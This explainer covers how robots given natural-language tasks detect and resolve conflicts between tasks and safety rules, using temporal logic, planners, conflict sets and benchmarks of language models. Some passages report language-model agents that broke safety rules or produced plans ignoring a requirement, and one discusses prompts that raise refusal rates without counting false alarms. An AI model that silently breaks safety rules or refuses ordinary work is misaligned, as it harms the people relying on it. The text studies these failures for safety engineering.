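# Conflicting and unsatisfiable safety constraints in robot tasks given in natural language

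## When a robot's task and its safety rules cannot all be met

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language from people such as nurses and warehouse workers, and software works out the movements. These robots also have safety rules that protect people, property or the robot itself and apply to every task. Usually a robot can do what the person asked and follow every rule, but sometimes no course of action does both. Researchers study how a robot can detect such a conflict and what it should do next, using formal logic, planning and control theory and, more recently, large language models.

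For example, a hospital robot must bring medicine to a ward within 10 minutes (T). It must never drive on a wet floor (S1), never enter the quiet ward after 22:00 (S2), and always keep its box locked (K); staff at the destination have their own key. T is a task requirement because it came with the nurse's request, while S1, S2 and K are safety rules. It is past 22:00, somebody has just mopped a corridor, and the floor there will stay wet for 30 minutes. Three routes lead to the ward.

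| Plan | Arrival | T (10 minutes) | S1 (wet floor) | S2 (quiet ward) | K (locked box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 min | kept, 6 min to spare | broken for 1 min | kept | kept |
| Route B | 14 min | missed by 4 min | kept | kept | kept |
| Route C | 7 min | kept, 3 min to spare | kept | broken for 3 min | kept |
| Wait, then Route A | 34 min | missed by 24 min | kept | kept | kept |

Every row has a failure. Waiting for the floor to dry only makes the delay worse, since 30 minutes of waiting plus 4 of driving is 34 minutes. K is not a problem on any route.

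### From words to motion

Turning the nurse's sentence into robot motion usually takes three steps. Software first translates the sentence into a specification, the full list of requirements in a formal language that a computer can check. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that meets the specification. Finally, a controller turns that sequence into motor commands and corrects for slips along the way. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, describe linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, as connecting language to planning and planning to control.

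Earlier tools for translating commands into logic restricted the English they accepted. The parser in LTLMoP, a toolkit mentioned in *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014), accepts only sentences that belong to a defined grammar. A language model removes that restriction. In the small-drone system in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the operator's command as a formula, along with a dictionary that ties each symbol to map coordinates. A filter then tests whether the drone can carry out the command, a planner computes the trajectory, and a laptop sends the waypoints by radio. The weak point is now the accuracy of the translation. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that after a wrong translation the planner will faithfully optimise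 for the wrong task.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains the standard planning method for LTL. The software converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress towards satisfying the formula. It combines the automaton with a graph of the robot's possible moves, so that each node records both the robot's location and its progress. It then searches the combined graph for a path that satisfies the formula. If the search finds none, this proves that no strategy can satisfy the formula, provided the model of the robot and building is accurate. Many recent robots instead use a language-model planner, which writes the list of actions directly from the request. If this planner fails to produce a good plan, that doesn't show whether one exists.

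Safety rules can enter at any of these steps, and designers disagree about where to put them. In the drone experiments, operators state obstacles and goals in a single command, and both end up in one formula. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses PDDL3, a planning language with a field for constraints that every valid plan must satisfy. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, keep the rules separate from the user's request. A designer writes the rules in English beforehand. A language model that isn't given the user's words then applies each rule to the robot's current map and expresses the result in LTL. An automaton uses this to test the plan that another language model made from the request. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, also translate English rules into LTL, but they ask an expert to verify the formulas and then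 check each action just before the robot takes it. *EvoPlan* (2026) applies safety rules at a lower level, as measurable limits on the robot's motion, and uses a separate, earlier layer to decide whether a task is appropriate.

The benchmark results in *SafeMind* (2025) support checking at several of these points. In that benchmark, an early filter on the language catches factual hazards, a check on the plan catches steps in the wrong causal order, and precise timing needs a monitor that runs immediately before execution.

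### Always, eventually, until

LTL starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is on a wet floor". Three operators turn these into requirements over time.

"Always" means that a statement holds at every moment, as in "the robot's box is always locked". A prohibition is an "always" with a "not" inside it, so S1 is written "always, not on wet floor". "Eventually" means that the statement holds at some moment, as in "the robot eventually reaches the ward". "p until q" is true if q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before that. In a household example from Yang and colleagues, the robot must not pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge. They write this as the robot not holding the pie until the fish is in the fridge.

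The definition of "until" requires q to happen, so a robot that touches neither pie nor fish violates the formula, though most people would say it had obeyed the sentence. A variant called weak until does not require q to happen, and some of the formulas in the same paper use it. Using the strong version by mistake adds a requirement, which can create a conflict that was not in the original English.

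LTL orders events without measuring them. "Eventually" is satisfied by a delivery next month. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time bounds and works on quantities such as distance and speed. The delivery becomes

F[0,10] ward ∧ G ¬wet ∧ G ¬quiet ∧ G locked

where F stands for "eventually", G for "always", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", and the brackets hold the bounds in minutes. (S2 binds only after 22:00, which is already the case.)

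STL also gives a score, called robustness, that measures how far a robot is from the boundary between meeting and violating a requirement. The score is positive if the robot meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For a rule that the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, the score at each moment is the distance in metres minus 0.5. The score for an "always" requirement is the lowest over the period, so a drive whose closest pass was 0.8 metres scores +0.3, and one whose closest pass was 0.2 metres scores −0.3. The score for an "eventually" requirement is the highest over the period. When two requirements are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of the two.

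Tumova and colleagues distinguish this spatial score from a temporal one, which measures tolerance to delay. For the deadline T, the natural temporal score is the number of minutes to spare: +6 on Route A, +3 on Route C and −4 on Route B. Scores make it possible to compare the sizes of violations, and much of the later work depends on them. But if one requirement is scored in metres and another in minutes, somebody has to choose a common scale before taking the lower of the two.

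### Four situations that look alike

Four different situations can lead a robot to break a rule or fail to move, and they can look the same to an observer.

Requirements may logically contradict one another. If the nurse adds "and unlock the box when you arrive", K requires the box to be locked at every moment, while the addition requires it to be unlocked at some moment. No sequence of events in any hospital can satisfy both, so the specification is unsatisfiable and only rewording it will help. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on a physical robot in which the safety rules contradicted the task. Two language-model agents, one given the rules in English and one that wrote robot code, continued the task and broke the rules. The system with the LTL monitor detected the contradiction and aborted before reaching any unsafe state. Three tests with a GPT-4 model from 2023 are weak evidence about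 language models in general. The monitor's result is more reliable because the monitor computes whether the automaton can still reach an accepting state.

A specification can be consistent and still be infeasible, meaning that the robot cannot satisfy it in its environment. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a virtual school bus must visit three pick-up points between 8:30 and 9:00, but one of them lies in a corner behind a school zone that is closed to traffic from 8:00 to 9:00. The team asked three language models to translate the mission and judge whether it was feasible. ChatGPT-4o judged it feasible because the pick-up point itself lay outside the closed zone, although the bus would have to drive through the zone to get there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 called the mission challenging but potentially feasible. The team's filter rejected all three translations. It works backwards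 from a goal to compute every starting state from which the vehicle can reach that goal in time, within the permitted area and under any modeled disturbance. If the real starting state is outside that set, the mission is infeasible.

The experiment used one map and three models that have since been superseded, so it is weak evidence about what current models can judge. The filter also has a limit, acknowledged in a footnote of the paper. It splits the formula into pieces and checks each separately, so it can miss a conflict between pieces that are each feasible alone. The hospital delivery has this kind of conflict. Route A meets T, Route B meets S1 and S2, and every route meets K, so all four requirements would pass if checked one at a time.

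The controller can also make a task infeasible. Kim and colleagues describe a robot that must tour several areas and return home while avoiding one of them. The user's map shows a gap wide enough for the robot to get past. But the controller follows the planned path only to within a margin that depends on the robot's maximum speed, so the planner has to enlarge the forbidden area by that margin, which closes the gap. The user still sees an open way home and doesn't know why the robot reports failure.

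The delivery belongs in this class. T, S1, S2 and K are consistent, and a hospital with a dry corridor that takes 9 minutes to travel and lies outside the quiet ward would satisfy them all. Usage in the literature varies. Raman and Kress-Gazit call a specification unsatisfiable if the robot cannot succeed whatever the environment does, and they include a robot told to patrol a workspace whose parts are not connected. Separating that case from contradiction is useful because a new door could make the patrol possible but would not help a robot meet a nurse's request that the box be both locked and unlocked.

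Sometimes success depends on what people or objects do. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a robot that must travel down a hallway to a goal but may not pass through a certain room while it senses a person. If the room empties, the robot gets through. If its sensor never stops reporting a person, the robot can keep the rule by wandering among the rooms it may enter, but it never reaches the goal. They call this livelock. A robot can also fail through deadlock, where it reaches a state with no permitted move. A specification like the one in this example is unrealizable, meaning that at least one permitted behaviour of the environment prevents every robot strategy from succeeding.

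The test is deliberately pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, although the person in the room is presumably not trying to stop the robot. One remedy is to add an assumption about the environment. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) computes the environment's winning strategies and then looks for assumptions that exclude them. For the hallway, the natural assumption would be that the person eventually leaves. The guarantee then holds only as long as the assumption does, and somebody should tell the user about the assumption. The delivery would move into this class if the hospital had a fourth corridor, short and dry, behind a door that only staff can open.

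A robot can also break a rule when its task and rules don't conflict. On an evening when nobody has mopped, Route A meets all four requirements, so a planner that sends the robot through the quiet ward has planned badly. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens in 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. They made sure that every task could be completed within its rules, so every violation was avoidable. In both of their test sets, a GPT-4 agent given the rules in English completed 100% of the tasks but kept the rules in only 56%. With expert-verified formulas and the monitor, the agent kept the rules every time and still completed 98% of the tasks.

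Later benchmarks keep the two measures separate for the same reason. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) scores plans for feasibility and safety separately, and reports how often a feasible plan is also safe. *SENTINEL* (2025) found that language models may correctly translate a rule about ordering into logic and then generate a plan that breaks it. Time limits like T were the hardest constraints for every agent in *SafeMind*, partly because language models miscount steps and partly because a coarse plan doesn't specify exact timing.

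A broken rule is poor evidence that a robot's task and safety rules conflict, and a language model's claim that the task is feasible doesn't reliably rule out a conflict. A better test is to search for a plan that completes the task and follows every rule. There is a conflict to resolve only if that search fails in a trustworthy model of the robot and its surroundings.

### Which requirements clash, and which may give way

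In the delivery example, the task requirement T conflicts with the safety rules. Without T, the robot could take Route B, which satisfies S1, S2 and K. In any conflict of this kind, giving up some or all of the task restores safety, though here the medicine may not be delivered as requested.

Safety rules can also conflict with each other, and giving up the task does not resolve such a conflict. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a self-driving car in a narrow, partly blocked lane with an ambulance approaching. The car must yield to the ambulance, never cross the double yellow line and keep a minimum clearance from obstacles and vehicles. There may be no manoeuvre that satisfies all three rules, whatever the passenger's destination. A conventional controller finds no solution and stops, leaving the car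 stationary in front of the ambulance. A similar conflict could arise in a hospital if robots must also clear the corridor for an emergency bed. A robot standing on a dry patch with wet floor on both sides would have to break either that rule or S1, even if its delivery were cancelled.

A second distinction is between hard requirements, which the planner must always meet, and soft requirements, which it may violate with a penalty when requirements clash. In Wu and Lyu's formulation, the score of a hard requirement must be at least zero, while the score of a soft one may fall to −δ, where δ is an allowance that the planner tries to keep small. If T is soft and the other three requirements are hard, an allowance of 4 minutes makes Route B acceptable. If all four are hard, the planner finds no acceptable route.

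Calling a requirement a safety rule does not settle whether it is hard or soft, so someone has to decide that separately, preferably before the robot starts its task. One approach is to make every safety rule hard and every task requirement soft. Ravichandran and colleagues do roughly this, keeping the safety specification fixed and letting the user's preferences give way where they must. This works as long as the safety rules are compatible with each other. In the ambulance case, two hard rules conflict, so no plan is possible. Wu and Lyu accordingly treat some rules as negotiable and give the robot's physical limits as an example of a non-negotiable requirement. Human drivers do much the same. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a driver who briefly leaves the lane to pass a parked car, because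 avoiding a collision matters more than keeping to the lane.

Treating requirements as hard or soft also changes what the planner computes. Tumova and colleagues distinguish between finding any behaviour that satisfies the specification and finding the behaviour that satisfies it to the highest degree. If the requirements conflict, the first problem has no solution, but the second can still produce a plan, and someone then has to decide whether that plan is acceptable.

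### Possible responses

Once a conflict is found, the robot or its designer has a few options, and published systems implement most of them. The drone system of Choi and colleagues asks the operator to change the command. Tůmová and colleagues compute the strategy that violates the rules least. Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, let the user specify beforehand which relaxations they prefer. Kim and colleagues look for the achievable specification closest to the original.

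| Response | What it means for the delivery |
|---|---|
| Ask | Ask the nurse whether arrival after 14 minutes would do |
| Violate least | Take the route with the smallest breach, by a measure fixed in advance |
| Revise | Replace the 10-minute deadline with a 14-minute one and plan again |
| Do part | Carry the medicine to the edge of the wet floor for someone to collect |
| Refuse | Decline the delivery and name the requirements that clash |
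| Stop | Stay put until a person gives a new instruction |

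## Detecting a conflict and finding which requirements cause it

Software can test for a conflict at several levels, from the wording of the requirements down to the robot's motion. The more detailed tests account for more of the world and usually take more computation. Failing the most detailed test doesn't show whether the fault lies in the request, the building or the robot, because a specification that contradicts itself fails every test. A planner that runs only that test can therefore detect a conflict without giving people the information they need to fix it.

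### Checking the formula alone

The cheapest check ignores the robot and the building. It tests only whether some sequence of events, anywhere, could satisfy the specification. Raman and Kress-Gazit use a SAT solver for this, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. SAT formulas have no notion of time, so the software makes a separate copy of every statement for every time step. Take K together with the nurse's extra request to unlock the box on arrival. Over three steps they become

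locked₀ ∧ locked₁ ∧ locked₂ ∧ (¬locked₀ ∨ ¬locked₁ ∨ ¬locked₂)

where ∨ stands for "or". No assignment satisfies this, and adding more steps won't change that.

Most solver calls in Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples took less than a millisecond on a laptop processor, although one small variant took about a minute per call. Choosing how many steps to write out is harder. If the rules leave the robot with no permitted move, the software can add steps until the contradiction appears, which it always will. If the robot can keep moving but never reach its goal, nobody has an efficient way to find the smallest number of steps that is enough. Raman and Kress-Gazit mostly used 15.

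Timed requirements are harder to check. Tumova and colleagues note that synthesis and verification for STL are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. Planners get around this by dividing time into steps, which introduces an approximation.

T, S1, S2 and K pass this check, which shows only that some robot in some hospital could comply.

### Searching the robot's map

The next check adds the map by searching a graph that combines the robot's locations with its progress through the formula. Some tasks, such as a patrol, never end, so the planner looks for a path into a loop that the robot can repeat forever and that contains an accepting state of the automaton. Tumova and colleagues call the path and loop together a lasso. If the model contains any successful plan, it contains a lasso-shaped one, so a finite search can determine whether the model has a plan for a task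 that never ends.

How much a rule enlarges the planner's search graph depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the hospital map has 40 locations. To handle the deadline, the planner adds a clock with the values 0 to 10, which gives 440 combinations of location and time. S1, S2 and K add almost nothing, because the planner can delete the nodes that break a prohibition. Rules about order add more, since the automaton has to record whether each required earlier event has happened. Ten independent rules of the form "not b before a" can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 automaton states, and the graph grows to about 450,000 nodes. In general the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, though Tumova and colleagues say it is usually much smaller in practice.

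If a completed search finds no lasso, no plan exists on the map, but the map may be out of date. For example, Route A may still work if the corridor has dried earlier than the map assumes.

### Treating the environment as an opponent

When people and doors also affect the outcome, the planner has to check that the specification is realizable. It does this by solving a game in which the environment determines the sensor readings and the robot chooses how to respond.

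For full LTL, this check may require an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Robotics researchers often use a restricted form called GR(1), which lists starting conditions, rules about single steps and goals to reach repeatedly, for both the robot and its environment. Raman and Kress-Gazit give the time for one check as at most proportional to (mnΣ)³, where m and n are the numbers of environment goals and robot goals, and Σ is the number of possible combinations of the statements' truth values. Adding one yes-or-no sensor doubles Σ, which multiplies this bound by eight.

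If the robot cannot win, the same kind of computation can produce a counterstrategy, a small state machine that selects sensor readings that defeat the robot whatever it does. In one example, one rule requires a robot to leave the room it is in if it sees a person, and another requires it to stay where it is if it sees a person. The counterstrategy has a single state, in which a person appears.

### When an optimizer reports infeasibility

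Discrete graphs leave out speed, momentum and the exact shape of a path. To plan these, many systems express the requirements as equations and inequalities and use an optimization solver to look for a trajectory that satisfies them. A solver may return "infeasible", but what that means depends on the solver.

Mixed-integer solvers handle "eventually" by adding a 0-or-1 variable for each time step. For T, the variable for a step can be 1 only if the robot is on the ward at that step, and at least one variable must be 1. The solver then searches the combinations of values, discarding whole groups that cannot succeed. If the robot's dynamics and the other constraints are linear or convex, a completed run shows whether all the requirements can be met together in the discrete-time model.

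The solver can miss a workable plan because of those time steps. Suppose the hospital does have a dry corridor that takes 9 minutes, and the solver looks only at minutes 0, 4, 8 and 12. At minute 8 the robot is still in the corridor, and minute 12 is past the deadline, so the solver reports that the task is infeasible, although the robot would arrive a minute before the deadline. Checking every minute fixes this, but the deadline then needs 11 yes-or-no variables instead of three. Tumova and colleagues name this growth in the number of variables as the method's main drawback.

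Nonlinear solvers avoid the yes-or-no variables. They replace the maximum in the "eventually" score with a smooth average that gives higher scores more weight:

smooth max = Σ μₜ exp(ημₜ) / Σ exp(ημₜ)

where μₜ is the score at time t and η controls the sharpness. The result is never higher than the true maximum, so a plan that passes really does satisfy the requirement, but a good plan can fail. Suppose a robot has to come within reach of a door handle, and its scores at two moments are +0.1 and −1 metres. The true score is +0.1, a success. With η = 1 the smooth version gives −0.17, a failure, and with η = 10 it gives +0.10. These solvers also search only near their starting guess. If one of them reports infeasibility, the most that follows is that it found nothing from that start.

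### "No plan found" and "no plan exists"

A planner timeout shows nothing about the part of the graph that was not searched. This is easy to overlook in software because a timeout and a completed search may return the same empty result.

When a sampling-based planner fails to find a plan, one may still exist. These planners pick random positions, connect those that the robot can travel between, and stop when the connections form a suitable path. Many are probabilistically complete, meaning that if a plan exists, the chance of finding it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. Suppose the only route goes through a narrow gap, and one sample in a thousand lands there. After 1,000 samples, the probability that the planner has missed the gap is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 5,000 samples, it is about 0.7%. It never reaches zero, so no finite run can prove that the gap isn't there.

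A language-model planner lacks even that guarantee because it doesn't search systematically. If it writes that the task is impossible, that is a prediction, and its value depends on how often such predictions are right.

Planning software should therefore distinguish between finding a plan, proving that the model contains none, and ending the search without an answer. Only a proof justifies telling the nurse that her request cannot be met.

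### Blocking one action at a time

Some systems skip the search and check each action just before the robot takes it. An early example is Safety Chip, an LTL monitor that Yang and colleagues built in 2023. A language model translates the English rules into LTL by replacing phrases that refer to objects and places with placeholders, translating the rest, and putting the names back. After an expert verifies the formulas, the software joins them into one automaton.

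The planner then proposes actions one by one. The monitor blocks any action that would leave the automaton with no way to reach an accepting state. A language model explains the violation in English, and the planner tries again with the explanation in its prompt. In one example, the planner proposes walking to the bathroom, which breaks a rule about entering the living room first. It then proposes the living room, which breaks a rule about the bedroom. On its third attempt, the planner visits the bedroom, the living room and the bathroom in that order.

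This works well when a plan exists. In tests on a physical robot with two tasks and up to ten rules, an agent with the rules in its prompt followed them in 34% of runs, and a code-writing agent did so in 55%. With Safety Chip and expert-verified formulas, the robot followed the rules in every run and still completed the task in 98% of runs. In the simpler simulated test, where the rules concerned only the order of visits to four rooms, using unverified formulas lowered safety to 84% and task completion to 76%. Yang and colleagues attribute the lost completions to mistranslated rules.

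All 20 simulated tasks were achievable under their rules, so the completion rates don't measure performance on impossible tasks. In the runs with mistranslated rules, an achievable task could also end in a string of blocked actions, as an impossible one might.

In the hospital example, suppose the filter contains S1, S2 and K. The planner proposes Route A, which the filter blocks at the wet floor, and then Route C, which the filter blocks at the quiet ward. The planner may then alternate between these two routes until someone stops it. Or it may choose Route B, where every movement is safe, and arrive after 14 minutes, missing the deadline. The filter allows Route B because the deadline is not one of its rules.

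Adding T to the filter has limited benefit because the alarm comes only when the clock passes 10, with the robot on Route B, four minutes short of the ward. The look-ahead that Yang and colleagues describe searches the rule automaton without a map. The automaton allows the robot to be on the ward at the next moment, so success remains possible until the deadline passes. Searching the automaton combined with a map would have found the problem before the robot moved. Designers can limit the number of retries, but a retry limit is another kind of timeout.

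### How often language models recognise an impossible task

Many robots now plan with a language model, so it would be useful if the model could detect impossible requests itself. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) measured this ability on 50 planning tasks written in ordinary language. A hidden formal model determined whether each task had a solution. Forty tasks had a solution and ten did not, usually because of a small change such as removing the only truck in a destination city. Each system could return a plan or declare the task unsolvable.

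The systems recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. Thirteen of the 22 successes by systems that planned without acting came from one task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. Adding a critic, which was a second call to the same model, produced no detections. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a system wrongly declared the task unsolvable only once.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests at a hospital are impossible. At these rates, the model flags about 9 of them as impossible, along with fewer than one of the 900 possible requests, so more than nine in ten of its flags are correct. But of the roughly 990 requests it doesn't flag, 91 are still impossible. That is 9.2%, compared with 10% of all requests, so the lack of a flag provides almost no information about whether a request is possible.

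The test had only ten unsolvable tasks and used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, all old models without extended reasoning. Models have since become much better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the newest models compete with the best classical planners on freshly made tasks. But finding a plan is a different skill from recognising that none exists. A program can check a plan by running through it, while showing that no plan exists requires ruling out every possible sequence of actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognised only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems.

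Tests on 2026 models show better detection, but with large gaps. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that call tools, such as a payment service. They took tasks that three strong models had completed and removed every tool that all the successful runs had used. Two annotators examined a sample of 283 altered tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, and the worst model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%.

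Dividing the work between two models changed the results more than the choice of model did. Qwen3.5-122B alone wrongly continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks. When it only planned and another model carried out the plan, the figure fell to 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a separate planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before acting, which exposes any that are missing. This may also help with a robot that has no gripper. It's less likely to help with the delivery, where no capability is missing and the conflict appears only when someone compares routes. A system that always stopped would score 0% on this measure, so interpreting the rate also requires a count of false alarms.

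*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, holding back on 39.0% of the instructions, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robot planning, held back on 16.5%. Of the instructions, 837 were contradictory, such as a request to hand over a block without touching it. GPT-5.4 often responded to these with a plan that ignored one of the requirements. Most of the other instructions were vague or referred to absent objects, so the overall percentages reflect general caution more than conflict detection.

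When Yeke and colleagues added a few lines of text explicitly telling the models that they could decline, along with examples, the rates rose sharply, to 93.6% for the robotics model and 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A hospital would also need to know how many ordinary deliveries the same prompt blocks, which the benchmark doesn't measure. *VLN-NF* (2026) includes a related navigation test in which an agent must report that its target is not in the place named in the instruction.

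More reasoning does not reliably help. Yeke and colleagues found that it made GPT-5.4 models less likely to hold back, perhaps because the extra reasoning produced workarounds. In the tool experiments, more reasoning lowered wrongful continuation by 14.6 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it by 4.7 points for the largest. None of these tests covers models released in the second half of 2026, which may do better. For now, language models are best used to translate the request, while a planner determines whether a solution exists.

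### Conflict sets and correction sets

Once a planner has proved that no plan exists, the next step is to find which requirements are responsible. If a robot has 40 rules and only three conflict with a nurse's request, telling her that the request conflicts with "the rules" doesn't help her much.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict set as a group of requirements that no plan can meet together, although dropping any one of them leaves a group that some plan can meet. A correction set is a group whose removal makes the remaining requirements achievable, although removing only part of it would not. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both need the evening, so those two form the conflict set. Either one alone is a correction set, and the shopping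 is irrelevant to the conflict.

The deletion method finds a conflict set by dropping requirements one at a time. After each removal, the planner searches for a plan that meets the rest. If it proves that no plan exists, the dropped requirement wasn't needed for the conflict and stays out. If it finds a plan, the requirement goes back in. For the delivery, this takes four planner calls.

| Call | Dropped | Tested | Result | Decision |
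|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | S1, S2, T | No plan exists | Leave K out |
| 2 | S1 | S2, T | Route A works | Put S1 back |
| 3 | S2 | S1, T | Route C works | Put S2 back |
| 4 | T | S1, S2 | Route B works | Put T back |

The conflict set is {S1, S2, T}. The robot can meet any two of these requirements together, so even checking them in pairs would miss the conflict.

Raman and Kress-Gazit prove that the method is correct. The remaining group is unachievable at every stage, so the final group is too. Each requirement that was put back was essential when the planner tested it, and it stays essential because later removals only shrink the group. The method calls the planner once per requirement, so 20 requirements take 20 calls, whereas testing every combination would take more than a million.

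The conflict sets determine the correction sets. No plan can satisfy every requirement in a conflict set, so a correction has to remove at least one requirement from each. The correction sets are exactly the groups of requirements that include at least one from every conflict set and have no unnecessary members. The delivery has only one conflict set, {S1, S2, T}, so {S1}, {S2} and {T} are each a correction set.

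The relation matters more when there are two conflicts. Call the nurse's request to unlock the box U. The conflict sets are now {S1, S2, T} and {K, U}, and a correction must take one requirement from each. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 correction sets: {S1, K}, {S1, U}, {S2, K}, {S2, U}, {T, K} and {T, U}. The calculation also works in reverse, since any group that includes something from all six must contain either both K and U or all of S1, S2 and T, which are the original conflict sets.

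One run of the deletion method finds only one conflict set, and which one it finds depends on the order in which the planner drops requirements. If the planner drops K first, the corridor problem remains, so K stays out and the run ends with {S1, S2, T}. If it drops T first, the box problem remains, and the run ends with {K, U}. If the robot reports only {K, U}, the nurse may withdraw U and then learn that the corridor problem remains. Finding every conflict set avoids this, but Fouilhé and colleagues warn that the number of conflict sets can grow exponentially with the number of requirements.

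A planner can also find a correction set directly. It starts with no requirements and adds them one at a time, leaving out any that would make a plan impossible. Adding K, S1, S2 and then T leaves out T, while adding T first and S2 last leaves out S2. Requirements added earlier therefore take priority over later ones, even if the programmer didn't intend to rank them.

Both methods must distinguish a search that fails to find a plan from a proof that none exists. Suppose the planner times out on the second call, before it finds Route A, and the software counts this as "no plan exists". S1 then stays removed, and if the remaining calls succeed, the reported conflict set is {S2, T}. The robot would tell the nurse that her deadline conflicts with the quiet-ward rule, although Route A satisfies both. The safe policy is to leave a requirement out only after proving that the remaining ones conflict,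 and to put it back after a timeout. The reported set may then include a requirement that plays no part in the conflict, but it will always contain a real conflict.

### Cores and counterstrategies

When the environment can interfere, the same method works with realizability checks in place of planner calls. Raman and Kress-Gazit call the result an unsynthesizable core, a minimal group of the robot's requirements for which no controller exists under the stated assumptions about the environment. In the hallway task, the robot must keep its camera on and may not enter a certain room while it senses a person. An earlier version of their tool highlighted all the safety rules, including the camera rule, which the core leaves out.

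Repeated realizability checks can be slow, so the software also derives cores from a counterstrategy. It fixes the sensor readings that defeat the robot, writes out the rules step by step as before, and gives the result to a SAT solver, which returns a minimal group of clashing clauses. This requires solving the game only once. But when the robot can keep moving without ever reaching its goal, the core may be misleading if the software writes out too few steps. In the hallway task, the robot needs more than eight steps to reach the goal even in an empty building, so with eight or fewer the solver returns only the map as the cause. With nine or more steps, the core includes the rule about people.

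The shortcut also works only if one fixed sequence of sensor readings defeats every response the robot could make. If the environment has to react to the robot's choices, Raman and Kress-Gazit go back to dropping requirements one by one.

A counterstrategy can also help a user understand the problem by experiment. In one demonstration, the robot is told to follow a person and to avoid the kitchen. The user plays the robot in a small game, while the software plays the environment and moves the person into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the program refuses the move and displays the instruction that forbids it. Explaining a conflict in words is a separate problem.

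Suppose the hospital also has a dry 5-minute corridor behind a door that only staff can open. The counterstrategy is to keep the door shut, and the core is again {S1, S2, T}. If the designer may assume that somebody always opens the door within 3 minutes, the robot arrives by minute 8 and the specification becomes realizable without changing any requirement. The core does not show this fix, because it lists only requirements on the robot and is computed with the assumptions about everyone else held fixed.

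## Telling a real conflict from a misread instruction

A planner can prove that a specification has no solution, but the specification may not match what people meant. A mistake in the wording or in the translation into logic can create a conflict that exists only in the formulas. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* that drone missions can be infeasible for this reason. It makes sense to check whether the conflict remains under other reasonable readings of the instruction before giving up a requirement.

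### Where false conflicts come from

| Source | What the person said | What the software assumed | What was actually the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear referent | "Bring me the cup" | The glass cup, which the robot may not carry | The user meant the plastic cup beside it |
| Unclear scope or timing | "Clean the lab and the office before noon" | Both rooms before noon, though the lab is locked until one | The deadline was only for the office |
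| Rule translated too broadly | "No deliveries to the quiet ward after ten" | Robots may never enter the ward after ten | Robots may pass through |
| Unstated exception | "Keep the fire door closed" | Closed at every moment, so no robot can go through | Closed except when someone is passing |
| Preference taken as a demand | "Get me a coffee, the third-floor machine is nicer" | The coffee must come from the third floor, which the robot can't reach | Any machine would do |
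| Outdated map | "Bring the medicine within 10 minutes" | The short corridor is still wet | The floor has dried |

Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, describe several ways an instruction can fail to identify an object. Several objects may match the description, none may match, or the wording may be too vague to pick anything out. In a team of robots, a matching object may also be somewhere one robot can't see. Their system builds a graph of the objects in a scene, with their attributes and positions. A language model queries the graph until it can either act or ask about the specific problem. In simulations, the system detected ambiguity at least 4% better than earlier methods, and success rates rose by at least 4% for a single robot and 15% for several.

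When the map is outdated, the wording of the instruction is fine, and the robot should look at the corridor again before it asks anyone. Some systems mistakenly ask first. Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) built CLARA, which sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. They acknowledge that if an object is merely out of sight, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user about it.

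### Checking every reading

To test for a false conflict, software can list the plausible readings of the request and the rules, then run the planner's feasibility check on them. If completed searches find no plan under any reading, the conflict is real, at least on the current map. If a single plan satisfies every reading, the robot can carry it out whichever reading is right. Otherwise the choice of reading matters, and the robot should usually ask.

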